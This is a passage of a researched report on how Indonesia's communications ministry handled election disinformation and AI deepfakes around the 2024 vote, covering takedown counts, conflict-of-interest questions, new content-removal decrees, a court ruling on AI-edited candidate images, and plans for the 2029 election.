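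The ministry added only 612 items in the ten weeks after 6 January, although that period included the last month of the campaign and the vote. Independent fact-checkers saw no such slowdown. Rumah Pemilu's *Disinformation Turbulence Ahead of the 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that Mafindo, an Indonesian fact-checking organisation, found 214 political hoaxes in January alone, about twice its monthly average for 2023. Tempo's *CekFakta.com Coalition Records 56 Hoaxes During Election Day* (2024) reports that a coalition of fact-checkers found 56 hoaxes on voting day.

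The removal figures conflict too. According to the counts that start on 17 July, the ministry had 946 items removed between 26 November and 6 January, but VOI's *Minister Of Communication And Information Claims Hoax Content Regarding The 2024 Election* (2024) gives only 51 removals between 28 November and 11 January. One of the two figures may count something other than posts.

The share of posts removed fell in January, but this does not prove that the platforms had become less cooperative, since the ministry had just sent them many new requests. In early January, Setiadi said that the ministry had proposed all 2,882 items for removal and was following up on those still online, but in March he said that it had only labelled the remaining posts because they were not too dangerous. One such post claimed that the coordinating security minister, Hadi Tjahjanto, wanted to run for president.

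By then 1,264 posts were still up. If the counts are consistent, at most 612 of them were new since 6 January, so the ministry had already tried to have at least 650 of the posts removed. The ministry may have changed its mind, or the platforms may have declined to remove them. BenarNews noted that Setiadi did not explain the choice to leave the posts online.

### Were there fewer hoaxes than in 2019?

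Setiadi said several times that the 2024 election had fewer hoaxes than the 2019 election. On 29 January he called this good news, saying it showed that Indonesians had "become smarter than before" (Cpiet, 2024, *Minister Budi Says Less Hoax in 2024 Election than in 2019*). His director general, Usman Kansong, had made the same comparison in December and credited digital literacy, among other factors.

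The ministry's count of issues partly supports the claim. Portal Jabar's *The Hoax Issue Rises Ahead of the Election* (2024) quotes Setiadi's figures of 714 issues for 2018–2019 and 204 for January 2023 to January 2024. The first period is almost twice as long, but the monthly rate still fell from about 30 to 16. However, the earlier figure includes the vote and the unrest that followed, while the later one stops four weeks before polling day. The Indonesian Cabinet Secretariat's *Gov't Identifies 1,645 Election Hoaxes* (2019) also gives a much higher number for 2019. If that number counted posts, the 3,235 in 2024 would be nearly twice as many.

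Mafindo, by contrast, found more political hoaxes in 2023 (1,292) than in 2019 (644). In 2018, the last full year before the 2019 election, it found 488, according to Rumah Pemilu (2024). Some of the increase could come from more checking, because Mafindo can count only what its fact-checkers examine. The number of hoaxes it found on all subjects also nearly doubled between 2019 and 2023, from 1,221 to 2,330, so the political share rose only slightly, from 52.7% to 55.5%.

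Mafindo's chair, Septiaji Eko Nugroho, said that there were more hoaxes in 2024 but that those of 2019 had deepened the divisions in society (Fajriansyah, 2024, *The Spread of Hoax News Increases During the 2024 Election*). By March the ministry had taken a similar position, saying that the climate had been better than in 2019 but that misinformation was just as rampant, according to BenarNews. It had also noticed that the subject of the misinformation had shifted from candidates' supposed ties to China and the banned Communist Party to invented endorsements and claims that state institutions were biased.

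Setiadi had reason to say the election was calmer, but he did not have good evidence that it had fewer hoaxes, let alone that voters had become smarter.

### Buzzers and the 12 million posts

At the March news conference, Setiadi blamed most of the hoaxes on buzzers, people paid to push political messages online, but reports differ on what he was counting. Antara reported him as saying that buzzers affiliated with certain groups spread 92% of the hoaxes. BenarNews quoted him as attributing to them "almost 92% of the misinformation chatter", which could include every share and comment.

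The ministry could support either version only if it knew who ran the accounts and whether anyone was paying them. Neither report explains how the ministry found this out or names the groups. Mafindo counted hoaxes for and against every candidate, and Septiaji said that buzzers were no longer the only source. He pointed to dozens of YouTube and TikTok channels and accounts that could each produce four or five misleading videos a day. Some of their owners may also have been buzzers, but the 92% figure is still unsupported.

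Setiadi also said that since 17 July 2023 TikTok had voluntarily removed 10.8 million posts and Google about 2 million. BenarNews presented these as election disinformation but gave no breakdown by subject. The posts are very unlikely to have all been about the election. By 27 January, the ministry's crawler had found 411 election items on TikTok, and Mafindo found 2,330 hoaxes of every kind on all platforms in the whole of 2023. Even if both missed most of what was there, the companies' totals are far larger. Those totals probably include posts that broke the companies' other rules, so they are a poor measure of how much election disinformation the platforms removed.

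### No count of AI-made hoaxes

Neither the ministry nor Mafindo appears to have published how many of these hoaxes involved AI. The ministry divided its totals by platform. Mafindo and its partners also sorted theirs by candidate and theme. For example, 33.1% of the most influential hoaxes claimed support for a candidate, and 3.9% concerned ethnicity or religion.

Such a count would have been difficult. Septiaji said that AI-made audio was among the hardest material to check and that fact-checkers' tools gave only 70% confidence. Fact-checkers could handle only 400 to 500 stories a month. In January, Wasisto Raharjo Djati, a political researcher at Indonesia's National Research and Innovation Agency, told BenarNews that the use of AI in the campaign was "still reasonable", but he gave no numbers to support this.

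## The dispute over how far the ministry could act, and the rules that followed

Some critics thought the government had done too little about AI in the 2024 election. Others thought the ministry already had too much power over what Indonesians could post, especially under a minister whose organisation supported Prabowo. These complaints are compatible, because Indonesia had no specific rule on how candidates could use AI and put few limits on how the minister could order content removed.

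### No election rule for AI

*AI and Elections* (2024), a commentary published two days after the vote by Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), called the KPU's hands-off stance on AI surprising. It said the commission had left voters to separate facts from fakes by themselves, although deepfakes were already a problem. Besides the Suharto video, it mentioned fabricated health claims attributed to a former health minister. It recommended public education about AI, for example in libraries, and detection tools that draw on local information, but admitted that current tools were not foolproof. Neither measure would have settled whether Golkar could use a dead president's likeness in its campaign, or whether it had to label the video.

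Alifian Arrazi, a research assistant at Gadjah Mada University's Center for Digital Society, argued that prosecutors could use the ITE Law against AI-made disinformation and hate speech, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Special Regulations on AI in Elections Need to Be Set* (2025). But he said that neither this law nor the KPU's campaign regulations specifically covered AI in elections, and the ministry's ethics circular did not either. He proposed rules on how candidates and parties may use AI, including a duty to disclose which content they made with it. He also wanted the election bodies to work with the agencies that handle AI.

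The circular also drew criticism because it was voluntary. Four days before the vote, the digital rights activist Damar Juniarto wrote that ethical violations were therefore not dealt with promptly or thoroughly. Juniarto (2024) wrote in *AI in the 2024 Indonesian election* that activists and academics found the circular "faint" and "unconvincing" compared with the European Union's attempt to define what AI may and may not do. He added that politicians were using AI to look younger and more attractive on posters, and that nobody had complained to the people who made the posters.

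Article 280 of the Election Law lists what campaigners may not do, but has no specific provision on AI. In *Urgensi Pengaturan Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Undang-Undang Pemilu* (2025), the law lecturers Hadi and Gandryani concluded that this gap had made it hard for the KPU and Bawaslu to deal with misuse of AI in 2024. They recommended a general law on AI and a revision of the Election Law.

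Most of this criticism applies to the KPU and parliament more than to Setiadi, who could not write the campaign rules. His ministry could already order platforms to remove a deepfake under MR5, but Indonesia did not require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. A disclosure requirement is less dangerous to free speech than a takedown power, because officials do not have to decide whether a political claim is true. They would still have to show that an unlabelled clip was made with AI, which the ministry found difficult even with the Mandarin video.

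### Projo backs Prabowo

Projo declared its support for Prabowo on 14 October 2023, five days before Setiadi warned about copied faces and voices. Tempo interviewed Setiadi on 8 August and again on 19 October. "We follow Pak Jokowi's orders," he told Tempo. He said that Widodo supported Prabowo without saying so openly and had never reprimanded Projo for backing Prabowo.

Tempo's reporters suggested to Setiadi that chairing Projo while he was a minister might be a conflict of interest. He answered that as a minister "my position has to be neutral", and that he would not use his power to help a candidate. He accepted that any official who makes decisions could abuse that power, and said this was why law, ethics and public oversight were important. He kept his own political preferences as an individual. He also said that all the ministry's civil servants had signed a neutrality pact.

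Setiadi was right that other ministers also had a side in the election, since some came from parties with candidates. But the checks he relied on only weakly constrained his own ministry. MR5 let him order a removal without a judge, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court had refused to make the government explain a block in writing before imposing it. The pact covered civil servants, but the minister held the power to give orders under MR5.

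The lawyer Gugum Ridho Putra invoked a stricter standard in a petition he filed with the Constitutional Court on 27 November 2023, the day before the campaign began. Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Putusan Nomor 166/PUU-XXI/2023* records that he cited a United Nations code under which officials' political activity must not "impair public confidence in the impartial performance of their functions". By that standard, Setiadi had a problem even if he never favoured Prabowo, because he chaired a group that backed one candidate while leading the ministry that decided which claims about all three were hoaxes.

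### The "human error" and SAFEnet's findings

The best-documented complaint about a particular post dates from early October 2023, shortly before Projo's declaration. Sofie Syarief, an Indonesian media researcher, had posted on X about an article in *Kompas*, the country's largest daily, which criticised Widodo's alleged use of intelligence to spy on political parties. X emailed her to say that the ministry had asked it to remove the post. She appealed to X and protested to the ministry, and the deputy minister then blamed "human error". This is Syarief's own account, published in Fulcrum's *The Declining Freedoms of Speech and Press in Indonesia*, so it gives only one side.

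The explanation is possible, because the ministry's staff were handling hundreds of posts that autumn and could have made a mistake. But the post criticised the president and cited a newspaper, so a basic check should have stopped the request. Syarief also points out that the Press Law protects journalism but not an individual's post about it. She learned of the request only because X told her, and few users could expect an answer from a deputy minister. Her case supports the view of the two judges who wanted the government to notify users itself.

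Syarief writes that SAFEnet, the digital rights group, recorded similar attempts at censorship around the February vote, but gives no number, so it is unclear how common they were. SAFEnet's annual report, *Digital Rights in Indonesia* (Takimai, Saputri and colleagues, 2024), covers 2023, and its section on freedom of expression deals mainly with complaints to the police. SAFEnet found that politically motivated complaints increased before the election. Party organisations and sympathisers filed most of these, usually for defamation or hate speech, against politicians and social media users. Over the whole year, complainants of all kinds reported 126 people for what they had said, and the number of complaints rose by 15.9%.

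The report also describes Cyber Troops 08, a group of Prabowo's supporters who tried to find the names and IP addresses of people they accused of smearing him. SAFEnet said only law enforcement should do this.

SAFEnet counted 30 cases involving 52 people from January to March 2024, according to *Kepmen Kominfo No. 522*, a policy paper by Malichatoen (2025) for the Alliance of Independent Journalists. SAFEnet's percentages for 2023 imply about 114 complaints, or 28 to 29 a quarter, so the number of cases barely rose at the height of the election, although more people were involved.

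These figures show that the ITE Law made political speech risky, but they reveal little about Setiadi's use of takedowns, because the complaints went to the police. Another SAFEnet count is favourable to him. Of the seven internet disruptions in 2023 that resulted from policy, six happened before July, when he took office, and none in the last quarter, when the campaign began. But this count would not include a request to remove a single post, such as Syarief's.

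### Denials on behalf of the president's sons

In September 2024, a month before he left the ministry, Setiadi publicly defended both of Widodo's sons. Social media users suspected that Gibran, by then vice president-elect, had run "Fufufafa", an account on the forum Kaskus that had insulted Prabowo after the 2019 election. They had noticed similar posts on Gibran's other accounts. The younger son, Kaesang Pangarep, faced criticism for flying to the United States by private jet. The Jakarta Post's *Minister defends Jokowi's sons regarding online account, private jet trip* (2024) reported that Setiadi denied the rumours.

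He may have been right about the account. But he had built his political career on supporting the family, and his ministry labeled other people's claims as hoaxes. Anyone who doubted his word about Gibran had a reason to doubt those labels too. A fact-checker outside the government could have reached the same conclusion without giving people that reason for doubt.

### What changed while Setiadi was minister

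Parliament approved a second revision of the ITE Law in December 2023, and it took effect in January 2024, weeks before the vote. The old offence of spreading false news had covered only losses to consumers. A new Article 28(3) made it a crime to knowingly spread false information online that causes public unrest. Prosecutors could now use the article against political deepfakes that led to unrest, but not against those that misled voters without causing any, such as the video of Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic.

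The revision also added Article 40A, which lets the government order platforms to change their systems or take other specified action. Platforms that refuse face penalties ranging from a written warning to the loss of access to Indonesian users. Previously, the ITE Law had dealt mainly with blocking particular content.

Some of the changes protected speech. In *Protecting Online Speech in Indonesia*, Budiman, Rahmawati and colleagues (2025) welcome a public-interest exception to defamation and a shorter list of groups that can invoke the hate speech article. But they still find the law inconsistent with international standards, and quote the International Commission of Jurists as saying it failed to fix the earlier version's main flaws. In March 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down two hoax offences from a 1946 law as "broad and unclear". Budiman and colleagues argue that the court's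 reasoning also matters for the fake-news offences in the new Criminal Code, which took effect in January 2026.

Their study also casts doubt on Setiadi's faith in rules and oversight. In 2021 the police chief, the attorney general and the then communications minister issued joint guidelines to stop prosecutions of legitimate speech. Budiman and colleagues examined 73 cases from the following years and found that the guidelines should have exempted more than 90% of them. Police and prosecutors knew about the guidelines but did not follow them.

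In February 2024, a presidential regulation on digital platforms and journalism came into effect. The government wanted it to give Indonesian news companies a fairer position against the platforms. Syarief objected that it also requires platforms not to help distribute news that breaks the Press Law, as judged by a new committee. In her view, this bypasses the rights of reply and correction, the established ways to settle a dispute with a newspaper.

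Setiadi's ministry then issued Decree 172 in March 2024, the month after the vote, to fine platforms that fail to remove prohibited content. MR5 had allowed fines since 2020 but had not set their size. According to Syarief, the decree lets the ministry fine a platform directly and cut off its access after three warnings. She feared that the ministry could now ignore protests like hers. The fines gave the ministry an alternative to blocking a whole service, which would affect millions of people who had posted nothing wrong. But ARTICLE 19 had criticised MR5 for giving platforms an incentive to remove lawful posts, and the fines strengthened that incentive.

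Decree 522 of 2024 carries the ministry's old name, so it probably also dates from Setiadi's term. It set out how to calculate the fines and planned a one-year pilot of a new system, SAMAN, for sending takedown orders and imposing penalties. The pilot covered pornography, gambling, terrorism, illegal finance, and illegal food, drugs and cosmetics, but not election hoaxes. This fits what Setiadi had told Tempo, that Widodo had instructed him to finish the phone towers and tackle online gambling. After the pilot, the ministry could extend the system to everything that Indonesian law prohibits.

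The decree calculates a fine by multiplying six indices and a maximum number of points:

- the type of content
- the type of user-generated content service
- the size of the business
- the number of warnings
- the platform's record of compliance
- how many people had opened or downloaded the content when the ministry asked for its removal.

The last factor makes sense for a hoax, which does more harm as more people see it. But if officials wrongly classify an accurate report as prohibited, its popularity also raises the fine, so the platform has the strongest incentive to remove the most popular stories.

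Malichatoen acknowledges that the decree was meant to improve content moderation and provide legal certainty. The decree requires the ministry to verify a request before it sends an order, and lets platforms object, but the ministry itself rules on the objections. Malichatoen recommends an exemption for journalism that meets the Press Law's standards, and a role for the Press Council before the ministry penalises anyone.

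### The Constitutional Court's ruling on candidates' pictures

On 2 January 2025, almost a year after the election, the Constitutional Court decided the case Gugum had filed before the campaign began. The Election Law defines campaigning partly as offering voters a candidate's "personal image". The court ruled that a candidate's pictures must be original, recent and not "excessively" manipulated with AI. According to the court's own report, MKRI's *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025), the court reasoned that voters have a constitutional right to correct information and that misleading pictures make it harder for them to choose.

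This was the first limit on AI in Indonesian election law, but it is narrow. Gugum had also asked for limits on manipulated voices, but the court's wording mentions only photos and pictures. It applies to how candidates present themselves, so it would not have covered the fake recording of Paloh or the video of Suharto, who was not a candidate. It could affect the retouched posters that Juniarto described, but it does not define excessive retouching. Prabowo's cartoon portraits are another hard case, because they were plainly not original photographs but were unlikely to deceive anyone.

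The court rejected Gugum's request to ban the president, ministers and regional leaders from campaigning for relatives. It reasoned that officials also have political rights, which they may use if they act ethically and do not abuse their authority or state resources. This reasoning is close to Setiadi's distinction between the minister and the private citizen. The court considered the Election Law's existing safeguards sufficient, but they concern campaigning, while Setiadi's critics were worried about takedowns.

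### Takedowns under Setiadi's successor

When Prabowo became president in October 2024, the ministry became Komdigi, and Meutya Hafid replaced Setiadi. Komdigi launched SAMAN under her in February 2025, although the decree behind it was older.

In June 2025, X told two Indonesian users that the ministry had reported their posts as allegedly illegal. Both posts concerned the riots of May 1998. One user accused the culture minister of leaving that month's mass rapes out of the country's history, and the other said that a former armed forces commander had also denied what happened. Malichatoen presents the notices as an example of restrictions on expression. As in Syarief's case, the users had criticised people in power and heard about the complaint from X.

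Decree 127 followed on 13 March 2026. It requires platforms to respond to takedown orders within four hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's digital tightrope* (2026). Under MR5, the ministry could already set this deadline for content it considered disturbing. For disinformation, the main change is that officials can now apply the deadline without calling a post disturbing.

The government says it needs stronger moderation to protect people from terrorism, child exploitation and disinformation. Critics fear that it will use the same powers to control political debate, and they had two examples in the months after the decree. In early April, Instagram hid a post by the independent outlet Magdalene from Indonesian users after a legal request from the ministry. The post presented findings about an acid attack on the activist Andrie Yunus, allegedly by military intelligence officers.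 Then YouTube, citing a legal complaint from the government, removed a video that the veteran politician Amien Rais had uploaded on 30 April. The video contained allegations about the cabinet secretary's private life and his relationship with Prabowo.

The Magdalene case is more worrying than the Rais case. The government could argue that Rais had attacked someone's reputation without evidence, and a court could have tested that claim. Magdalene was reporting on alleged violence by agents of the state, which is the kind of story a government should have the least power to hide.

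### Bawaslu prepares for 2029

By 2026, Indonesia still had no specific rule on deepfakes. In March 2026, Irvan and Setiawan wrote in *Criminalization Policy of Deepfake in Indonesian Elections* that this had created legal uncertainty. Responsibility for online campaigns was also still divided. After discussions with the KPU, Bawaslu, the Press Council and others, Remotivi concluded in *Menata Ulang Regulasi Kampanye Politik di Era Digital* (2025) that reform had to start with the legal framework.

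In September, Bawaslu member Lolly Suhenty said the agency was teaching its election supervisors what AI is, how it works and how to use it. *Jurus Bawaslu Hadapi Ancaman Deepfake Pemilu 2029* (Habibie, 2026) quotes her as saying that people expect deepfakes to run wild, so regulation has to come first. She hoped new rules would give Bawaslu clear authority to supervise the use of AI. In 2024 the agency could recommend removals to the ministry, but had no specific mandate on AI.

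Parliament has a chance to provide one as it revises the Election Law. *Panja Tetapkan 10 Isu Strategis RUU Pemilu, Ditargetkan Rampung Desember* (Al Fiqri, 2026) lists the ten issues that parliament's working committee chose for the bill on 5 October. They include "the application of digital systems" as well as election disputes and law enforcement, but not AI by name. A rule on deepfakes could fit under either heading, though "digital systems" may only mean technology for running the vote.

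The committee at first aimed to pass the law in December 2026. Three days later, parliament put Bahtra Banong of Gerindra, Prabowo's party, in charge of the committee (CNN Indonesia, *DPR Tunjuk Bahtra Banong sebagai Ketua Panja RUU Pemilu*, 2026). By 26 October the timetable had slipped, and Ahmad Doli Kurnia, a Golkar member of the commission handling the bill, said the draft should be ready by the end of December and the law passed by the end of March 2027 (Utama, *Komisi II DPR*, 2026). Gerindra and Golkar both used AI in their 2024 campaigns, so their politicians would be writing limits on methods their own parties had used.

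On 30 November, Bawaslu launched the method for its 2029 election vulnerability index, which has six dimensions instead of the four used in 2024. The new ones cover the information voters receive, including disinformation and hate speech, and the ability of supervisors to respond. The agency plans to process the data in 2027. At the launch, its chair, Rahmat Bagja, said there were still no rules on AI (Habibie, 2026, *Bukan Sekadar Medsos, Bawaslu Bidik AI dan Ekosistem Digital untuk Pemilu 2029*). He wanted the rules written first, then a plan for dealing with violations, both in 2027.
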